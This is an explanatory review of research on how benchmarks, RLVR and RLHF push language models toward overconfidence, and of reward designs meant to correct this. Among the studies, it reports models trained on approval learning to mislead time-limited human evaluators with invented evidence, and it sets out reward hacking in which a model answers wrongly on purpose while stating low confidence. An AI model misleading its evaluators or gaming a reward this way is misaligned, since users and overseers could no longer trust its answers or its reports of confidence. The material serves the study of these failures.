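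Kalai and colleagues' argument is mainly about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They reviewed ten influential ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software repair passes its tests. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a reply with factual errors may get a 5 or 6. Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so benchmarks can encourage guessing even if the training reward does not.

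A later version of the argument, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so its accuracy had been lower at first because it declined questions it could have answered correctly. The example also shows that developers can resist the incentive, since OpenAI produced a model that often declines to answer even though this lowers its accuracy.

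A model can guess without being overconfident, however. One that guesses a date and states 5% confidence is well calibrated if about 5% of such guesses are correct. The incentive to guess explains why models stop saying "I don't know", but not why they are so confident when they answer.

### Sharpening

Part of the explanation is that training on correctness concentrates probability on fewer answers, an effect called sharpening. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which is best when the model gives A a probability of 60%. With a reward of 1 or 0, a model that answers A with probability $x$ has an expected reward of

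$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,$$

which is highest at $x = 1$. Always answering A is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for a model that splits its answers 60/40. But the model now gives A a probability of 100%. Repeated sampling wouldn't reveal the problem either, because every sample would agree.

A penalty for drifting from the original model weakens this effect. If the original model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the optimal odds of A against B are $1.5 \times e^{0.2/\beta}$. The optimal model then answers A 92% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 99% when it is 0.05. Many developers now omit the penalty, as Damani and colleagues did in their experiments.

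Reasoning before answering also inflates the answer's token probability, since the model has usually settled on an answer before it writes that token. If it concludes A in six out of ten chains of reasoning and B in the other four, the answer token still has a probability near 100% in all ten. The model's uncertainty appears in the variation between chains, which the final token's probability doesn't reflect.

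### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied this effect in tasks where a model chooses from a short list of options. They used three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 commonsense multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and, separately, on 500 prompts from OpenAI Moderation, which it had to label safe or unsafe. For each task, they also tested the models on a similar dataset not used in training. They measured confidence as the probability of the decision token, the token that names the chosen option.

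They compared RLVR (using GRPO) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which directly raises the probability of the correct label. SFT uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, so it should favor calibration. The table gives accuracy and ECE, averaged over the three model sizes. The last column shows the results of a correction that Yaldiz and colleagues propose.

| Test set | Before training | SFT | RLVR | RLVR with correction |
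|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used in training) | 75.0%, 0.23 | 76.3%, 0.07 | 79.8%, 0.19 | 78.4%, 0.13 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 86.3%, 0.12 | 86.9%, 0.05 | 91.1%, 0.08 | 92.5%, 0.03 |
| OpenAI Moderation (used in training) | 79.4%, 0.19 | 86.5%, 0.04 | 88.5%, 0.11 | 88.9%, 0.08 |
| XSTest (new) | 79.8%, 0.19 | 83.0%, 0.09 | 84.6%, 0.15 | 85.4%, 0.10 |

RLVR was more accurate than SFT in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, but SFT had the lower ECE in all 12.

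RLVR lowered ECE compared with the original models. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of this drop to better accuracy, and their figures support that explanation. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives the average confidence. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, that sum is 67.5 + 29.9 = 97.4% before training and 73.7 + 24.4 = 98.1% after RLVR. The model's average confidence rose by 0.7 percentage points, while its accuracy rose by 6.2.

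The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the SFT models answered immediately while the RLVR models reasoned first. An SFT model therefore produces its decision token before any written reasoning has determined the answer. Two further experiments suggest that this difference matters.

In one experiment, researchers sampled 64 answers per question from the models before any RLVR training. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of the samples, depending on the model and dataset. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already produces, and these models produced almost no answers with moderate confidence, so even a reward for well-calibrated token probabilities would have had little to select from. For this type of confidence, RLVR mostly preserved overconfidence that was already there.

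In the other experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues took questions that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, and again its confidence was usually close to 1. They conclude that the decision token only extracts a decision already reached in the reasoning. The evidence for this is strong, since the token matched the reasoning even when it was about another question. It is less clear whether the model has a better estimate of its uncertainty somewhere else. The researchers assume that the conflicting reasoning made the model less sure internally, but the experiment doesn't test this.

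One correction gives the decision token its own loss and trains the rest of the text with GRPO. After a right answer, the target for the chosen option is a probability of 100%. After a wrong answer, the target is an equal probability for every option. The target for the wrong option goes no lower than that, since the model might then output an option that contradicts its own reasoning.

The correction reduced ECE compared with ordinary RLVR in all 12 combinations, by up to 8.4 percentage points. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved in most of them, and fell by at most 2.7 points. SFT still had lower ECE than the corrected RLVR in 9 of the 12.

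The loss's target probably explains some of the remaining calibration error. If a model's choices are right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options, the new loss is lowest when the decision token has a probability of $p + (1-p)/K$, not $p$. In the moderation task, which has two options and an accuracy of about 88%, this target is about 94%. A model that minimized the loss perfectly would therefore still be about 6 points overconfident on average. The corrected models had ECEs of 7 to 9 points on the moderation data they trained on.

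### How calibration error can fall while confidence becomes less informative

Damani and colleagues compared the verbalized confidence of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after RLVR. They trained it on 20,000 multi-paragraph questions from the HotpotQA dataset and, in a separate run, on 15,000 mathematics problems. For two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to guess, and the reward encouraged it to do so.

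| Training data and test | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | Base | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
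| | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | Base | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose, even though the model also became more confident. The RLVR model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model would get exactly these values if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer and was right 63% of the time, so the RLVR model must have given near-certain confidence almost every time. The base model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93%. Confidence therefore rose by about 7 points and accuracy by 23, which narrowed the gap between them by 16.

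A larger example shows how much information this can destroy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers before training, 50 with 95% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 50 with 85% confidence, of which 10 are right. Its ECE is 0.50, but its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71. After training, it gets 65 answers right and claims 100% confidence in all 100. The ECE falls to 0.35, but the confidence no longer helps a user decide which answers to check. The loss in Damani and colleagues' experiment was smaller because the base model's confidence was already barely informative.

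The mathematics results follow the same pattern. ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26 as accuracy rose, but AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47, so the trained model was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

On other kinds of task, the model trained on HotpotQA became more confident but hardly more accurate, so its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model trained on mathematics became almost 5 points more accurate on other tasks, but its ECE still rose from 0.45 to 0.49.

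This out-of-domain harm may come partly from how the researchers asked for confidence. They told the base model to analyze its confidence before answering, but they gave the RLVR model no such instruction and got a number by adding a sentence to the end of its reply. When they asked the HotpotQA-trained RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on the other tasks was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. On HotpotQA itself, the same request reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the finding of overconfidence in the training domain is better supported.

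### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, which should give them more chances to notice their mistakes. Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether this makes the models better calibrated.

The most favorable evidence comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same four underlying models, each with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Every model had to solve the question, assess its own confidence and choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in every column, probably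 through a copying error, so the exact count is uncertain.)

Better accuracy does not explain the whole difference in calibration between reasoning models and ordinary ones. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly and its ordinary counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and the higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models at ten-percent intervals in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. Calibration generally improved as the reasoning models went on, but not consistently for the ordinary models. To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, they edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen, and had it state its confidence again. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, removing the model's explicit assessment of its confidence raised ECE only from 0.042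 to 0.063. Removing detours, such as alternatives considered and steps retracted, raised ECE to 0.161 and lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.73. Making the models reason longer by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models decline to answer questions that have no definite answer. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including mathematics and science problems from which the researchers deleted necessary information. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model expressed doubt, asked for clarification or otherwise avoided a definite answer. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

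Two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, and often invented information that the questions left out. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Both of these reasoning models learned largely by imitating reasoning that other models had written, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of outcome rewards. Tülu 3 is a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the earlier stages, imitation of good answers and training on preferences, improved abstention on most kinds of question, but that abstention declined after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards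 (RLVR). They suspect that rewards for clear-cut answers make models less willing to leave a question open, though they did not test that explanation directly.

Damani and colleagues report that a third study, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei et al., 2025), found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so with deeper reasoning, but that introspection can improve their calibration.

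These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yoon and colleagues showed only that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones, which doesn't mean they are well calibrated. Their models rarely stated a confidence below 55%, and R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.20 on the harder of two sets of factual questions. They also used questions that had answers and asked every model to state its confidence, whereas AbstentionBench tests whether a model raises doubts without being asked.

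The prompt may matter so much because the reasoning often contains doubts that the final answer leaves out. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the answers, and both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often when the prompt encouraged it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. A likely explanation is that reasoning produces useful information about uncertainty, but a reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to include it in the answer. None of these studies tested both parts of this explanation together.

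More recent models have the same weakness. In February 2026, the *Nature* paper's team gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some runs, the prompt told the models that declining to answer would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right was higher than that percentage. All four would have scored better by declining every question, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right when declining earned 75% credit, and fewer than 90% when it earned 90%. The models declined more often when the credit was higher, but not often enough.

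## Human ratings and learned reward models

A verifier that compares a final answer with a reference gives the same reward however the model words its reply, but human raters also react to the wording. They often can't check a medical claim or a long program in the few minutes they have, so they judge partly by how the answer reads. The outcome that RLHF rewards is therefore the rater's approval, which tracks the truth only as far as the rater can check the answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

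Even a slight preference for confident wording can have a large effect after training. Developers usually fit the reward model $R$ to pairs of answers by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the answer that the rater chose for prompt $x$ and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. Suppose raters compare a confident and a hedged version of the same answer, and 60% choose the confident one. The loss is lowest when the confident version scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. If the model originally used each version half the time and the penalty for drifting has strength $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model prefers the confident version by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or 58 to 1. It then sounds confident 98% of the time.

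Optimization can produce overconfidence even when raters have no such preference. In the earlier example, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. If the model starts by giving the answers in those proportions and 60% of raters prefer A, the same calculation gives odds of 1.5 × 58, or about 87 to 1, so the model answers A 99% of the time. The same sharpening occurs in RLVR.

### Calibration before and after post-training

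Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters matched how often those letters were right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

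RLHF versions of these models looked badly calibrated, but one adjustment largely corrected their calibration on three sets of questions. Kadavath and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by a "temperature" of 2.5 and rescaled the results to sum to 1. With two options, this turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. The success of such a simple correction suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. The same is true in the example with fair raters, where RLHF raises the original odds of 1.5 to the 11th power and a temperature of 11 would restore them exactly.

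OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) showed calibration plots from before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

That left the question of whether these models could state their confidence better in words. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, put about 2,800 factual questions to five RLHF models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Many such models did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers per question. The table gives GPT-4's ECE. (They describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so these figures may not be comparable with others.)

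| GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Verbalized, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Verbalized, four guesses with a probability for each | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Verbalized confidence was usually better calibrated than sampled confidence in the other models too, although Claude 1's single-guess verbalized confidence was worse on two of the three question sets. Sharpening is a plausible explanation for the overall pattern, because it makes samples agree more often without necessarily raising the confidence the model writes. The comparison uses two confidence measures from the same trained models, so it does not show whether RLHF also inflates the written confidence.

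In later work, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the calibration of pretrained models to the logarithmic loss and see no reason to expect it under other objectives. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with SFT on example replies, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two, trained only with the logarithmic loss, did better. The researchers measured agreement between sampled answers, so a more confident tone cannot explain the difference.

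Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On multiple-choice questions, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised the ECE of the token probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat format, which marks who is speaking, raised ECE to 0.22. ECE with the chat format varied widely across models and was 0.11 for the largest Llama model and 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model. The comparison covers each developer's whole post-training process, so it does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

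These models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong answers that the researchers had inserted. The effect may be smaller for answers that the model chose itself.

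### Reward models that favor stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. They used about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a dataset that labels one answer in each pair as better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, with a random score from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The prompt explained the scale. The table shows how often each model preferred the option described. Its last row shows the Llama-3 reward model after a correction called PPO-M.

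| Reward model | Better answer, no confidence stated | High confidence, same good answer | High confidence, same bad answer | Bad answer with high confidence over good answer with low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Llama-3 reward model after PPO-M's correction | 82% | 64% | 38% | 31% |

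Preferring high confidence on a good answer is reasonable, so the preference for high confidence on a bad answer is the clearest sign of bias. The bias could also outweigh quality. ArmoRM chose the worse answer in 8% of pairs when neither answer had a stated confidence, but in 59% when the stated confidence was high for the worse answer and low for the better one.

The experiment does not show where the bias comes from. Leng and colleagues note that training data for reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the models probably did not learn the bias from people's reactions to such scores. They may have learned to favor confident wording because raters like it, and extended that preference to numbers. They may also treat "Confidence: 2" as a sign that the answer is poor, as it often would be in ordinary text.

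### PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm many developers use for RLHF. Neither requires knowing which answers are correct.

PPO-M (PPO with calibrated reward modeling) fine-tunes an existing reward model before the language model's training begins. Each chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$ appears once with a high confidence score $h$ and once with a low one $l$. The loss is

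$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr).$$

The correction trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. It reduced how often the Llama-3 reward model preferred high confidence on bad answers from 94% to 38%, and hardly changed how well the model ranked answers without stated confidence.

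PPO-C (PPO with calibrated reward calculation) leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. The algorithm removes the stated confidence from a reply, gets a score $\hat{r}$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent scores. The adjusted reward is

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. A reply that scores 2 gets 2.8 if it states 90% confidence and 1.6 if it states 30%. A reply that scores 0 gets −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.4 with 30%. High confidence therefore pays only when the reward model considers the reply better than average.

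The researchers trained SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts. For PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a confidence score. As a control, they trained on the same prompts with the uncorrected reward model. The table shows accuracy, ECE and AUROC for verbalized confidence, averaged over six question sets, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

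| Training | Llama3-8B: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Mistral-7B: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.9%, 0.39, 0.56 | 58.5%, 0.37, 0.56 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.2%, 0.35, 0.56 | 59.5%, 0.37, 0.55 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, uncorrected reward | 58.8%, 0.40, 0.52 | 59.6%, 0.37, 0.54 |
| PPO-M | 60.2%, 0.32, 0.56 | 59.6%, 0.30, 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 59.7%, 0.27, 0.56 | 59.7%, 0.32, 0.57 |

PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, question set and prompting style, and PPO-C had a lower ECE in all 24. In one of the largest improvements, PPO-C reduced Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 on commonsense questions answered without reasoning. General performance declined little, if at all. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

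However, the improvement was mostly in calibration. The models stated lower confidence, which was closer to their actual accuracy. Their confidence scores were still poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of about 0.56 for both methods.

PPO-C's design may contribute to this, because its adjustment is linear in $s$, like the improper linear score. If a reply has a 70% chance of scoring one point above the average and a 30% chance of scoring one point below, the expected adjustment is 0.8(s − 0.5), which is highest at 100% confidence. Full optimization would therefore push stated confidence to the extremes, so the lower ECE probably depends on training stopping well before that point. PPO-M has a related weakness. Its loss compares only high and low confidence scores, so the reward model doesn't learn whether 60% or 80% is more appropriate.

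Leng and colleagues also applied PPO-M's loss to a Mistral model trained with DPO. On TruthfulQA without reasoning, ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.10. Further ordinary DPO on the same data reduced it to 0.21, so the new loss accounts for only part of the improvement.

### Evaluators with limited time

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote programs. The researchers hired people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without telling them which outputs were which. The 35 people who judged the reading task could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes per question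 and could run their own tests.

For the reading questions, the training reward came from one of two reward models. One was a general model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies, and the other was fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. For programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, which were chosen to imitate how the students checked code.

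| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than they would have by flipping a coin between the two answers. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong answers on the reading task with 100% confidence, but their stated confidence is unreliable because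 the payment scheme discouraged them from reporting 50%.

A later reanalysis casts doubt on how much this reveals about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the reading passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to 482. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened passage lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not determine whether the answer was right.

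Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages and switched to the newer Llama 3.1 with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to incomplete passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Some of the original result therefore depended on the older model or its prompts. They found that training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the models in the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation.

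Wen's team replied that they had limited the information intentionally, since human raters can't check long documents either. That is true of some rating work, and the experiment shows what can happen when feedback carries almost no information about the truth. But the original paper presented the setup as standard RLHF without mentioning these restrictions, so its figures are poor estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

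### Separating biased rewards from sharpening

Sharpening would also raise a model's confidence, so high confidence after RLHF doesn't prove that raters reward confidence. The temperature correction and the comparison of Mistral versions both concern answer probabilities, and sharpening can explain those results even if raters have no preference for confident wording. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that Xiao and others (2025) call this "preference collapse," in which the model neglects alternative answers that may be correct.

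Leng and colleagues' training runs make it possible to roughly separate the effect of ordinary PPO on verbalized confidence from the effect of rewarding stated confidence directly. Accuracy plus ECE again serves as an estimate of average confidence. For Llama3-8B, this estimate was 93.6% before PPO, 94.7% after ordinary PPO, which did not ask for confidence scores, and 99.2% in the control run, where the uncorrected reward model could score the stated number. Most of the increase therefore appeared only when the biased reward applied directly to stated confidence. For Mistral-7B, which used a different reward model, the estimates were 95.4%, 96.4% and 96.9%, so rewarding stated confidence directly added much less.

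The evidence about human raters is less direct. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, but those answers also came with better arguments and more convincing false evidence. Unlike Leng and colleagues' experiment with reward models, this one did not vary confidence alone.

Developers can correct for sharpening by adjusting the model's probabilities after training. Temperature scaling does this using questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a pretrained model's confidence instead of known answers. With the small model Gemma-3-12B, this method reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.21 to 0.07. Such corrections can moderate exaggerated probabilities, but they cannot recover distinctions that training has erased between answers, and they don't change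 how confident the model's prose sounds.

A reward model that scores answers higher for stating high confidence needs a correction before or during training, as in PPO-M and PPO-C. Both methods still treat approval as a sign of quality. If raters choose a wrong answer because they can't check it, PPO-M trains the reward model to score that answer higher when it states high confidence.

Raters in that position need more time or better information, such as the source document or tests they didn't have to write themselves. In a control run, Wen and colleagues replaced the reward that imitated human judgment with one for correct answers. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

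## Reward functions that make honest confidence optimal

When a verifier can check answers, developers can also score the stated confidence against the result. RLCR does this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

An answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. At zero confidence, the reward is 0 either way.

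Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The correctness reward averages $p$, and the Brier penalty averages $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, so the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the model does best by stating $q = p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. In the earlier example, where answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, answering A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and answering B with 40% confidence earns 0.16. Answering A with 100% confidence earns only 0.20.

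RLCR changes the confidence the model writes next to its answer, but it doesn't prevent sharpening, because the optimal model still answers A every time.

In training, GRPO compares these rewards within a group. For example, a model might answer one question four times, twice correctly with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and twice incorrectly with confidences of 0.9 and 0.2. The rewards are then 0.99, 0.75, −0.81 and −0.04, with a mean of 0.22. Damani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean: 0.77, 0.53, −1.03 and −0.26. Under RLVR, the advantages would be 0.5 for each right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. RLCR therefore discourages the confident error about four times as strongly as the hesitant one.

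RLCR also changes how much reward a model gains from becoming more accurate. Raising the chance of a right answer from 85% to 95% adds 0.18 to an honest model's expected reward, but raising it from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02. Under RLVR, both improvements add 0.10. RLCR may therefore give models less incentive than RLVR does to improve on very hard questions.

### How a reward can favor wrong answers

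Other proper scoring rules might seem to work equally well in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, a right answer would earn $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. If the model has a 50% chance of being right and says so, its expected reward is

$$0.5(1 - 0.693) + 0.5(-0.693) = -0.193.$$

But the model could write an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence near zero. This earns about $\ln 1 = 0$, which is better than −0.193, so the reward favors a useless answer with perfectly calibrated confidence.

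Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). The Brier score has the same problem if its penalty is too large. The table shows the expected reward of a model that honestly reports its chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Correctness plus logarithmic score | Brier penalty alone |
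|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever the expected reward for an honest attempt is negative. With the doubled Brier penalty, this happens on questions where its chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. With only the Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, an honest attempt never earns more on average than a deliberate error.

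### Conditions for a reward that resists gaming

Tan and colleagues describe a reward with two functions, $f(c)$ for a right answer given with confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. They require three properties. Interpretability means that $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls. Proper scoring means that reporting honest confidence gives the highest expected reward. Best effort means that an honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right.

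Their theorem reduces these properties to a short test. For smooth functions, a reward has all three, allowing for ties, exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0),$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as confidence approaches zero. If the common ratio is always below zero, there are no ties, and honesty and best effort are strictly better than the alternatives.

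Under a proper scoring rule, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence $c$ equal to its probability $p$ of being correct. If the reward is $f(c)$ for a correct answer and $g(c)$ for an incorrect one, the expected reward is $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. Its slope with respect to $c$ must be zero at $c = p$, so $p f'(p) = -(1-p) g'(p)$, or equivalently $\frac{f'(p)}{1-p} = -\frac{g'(p)}{p}$.

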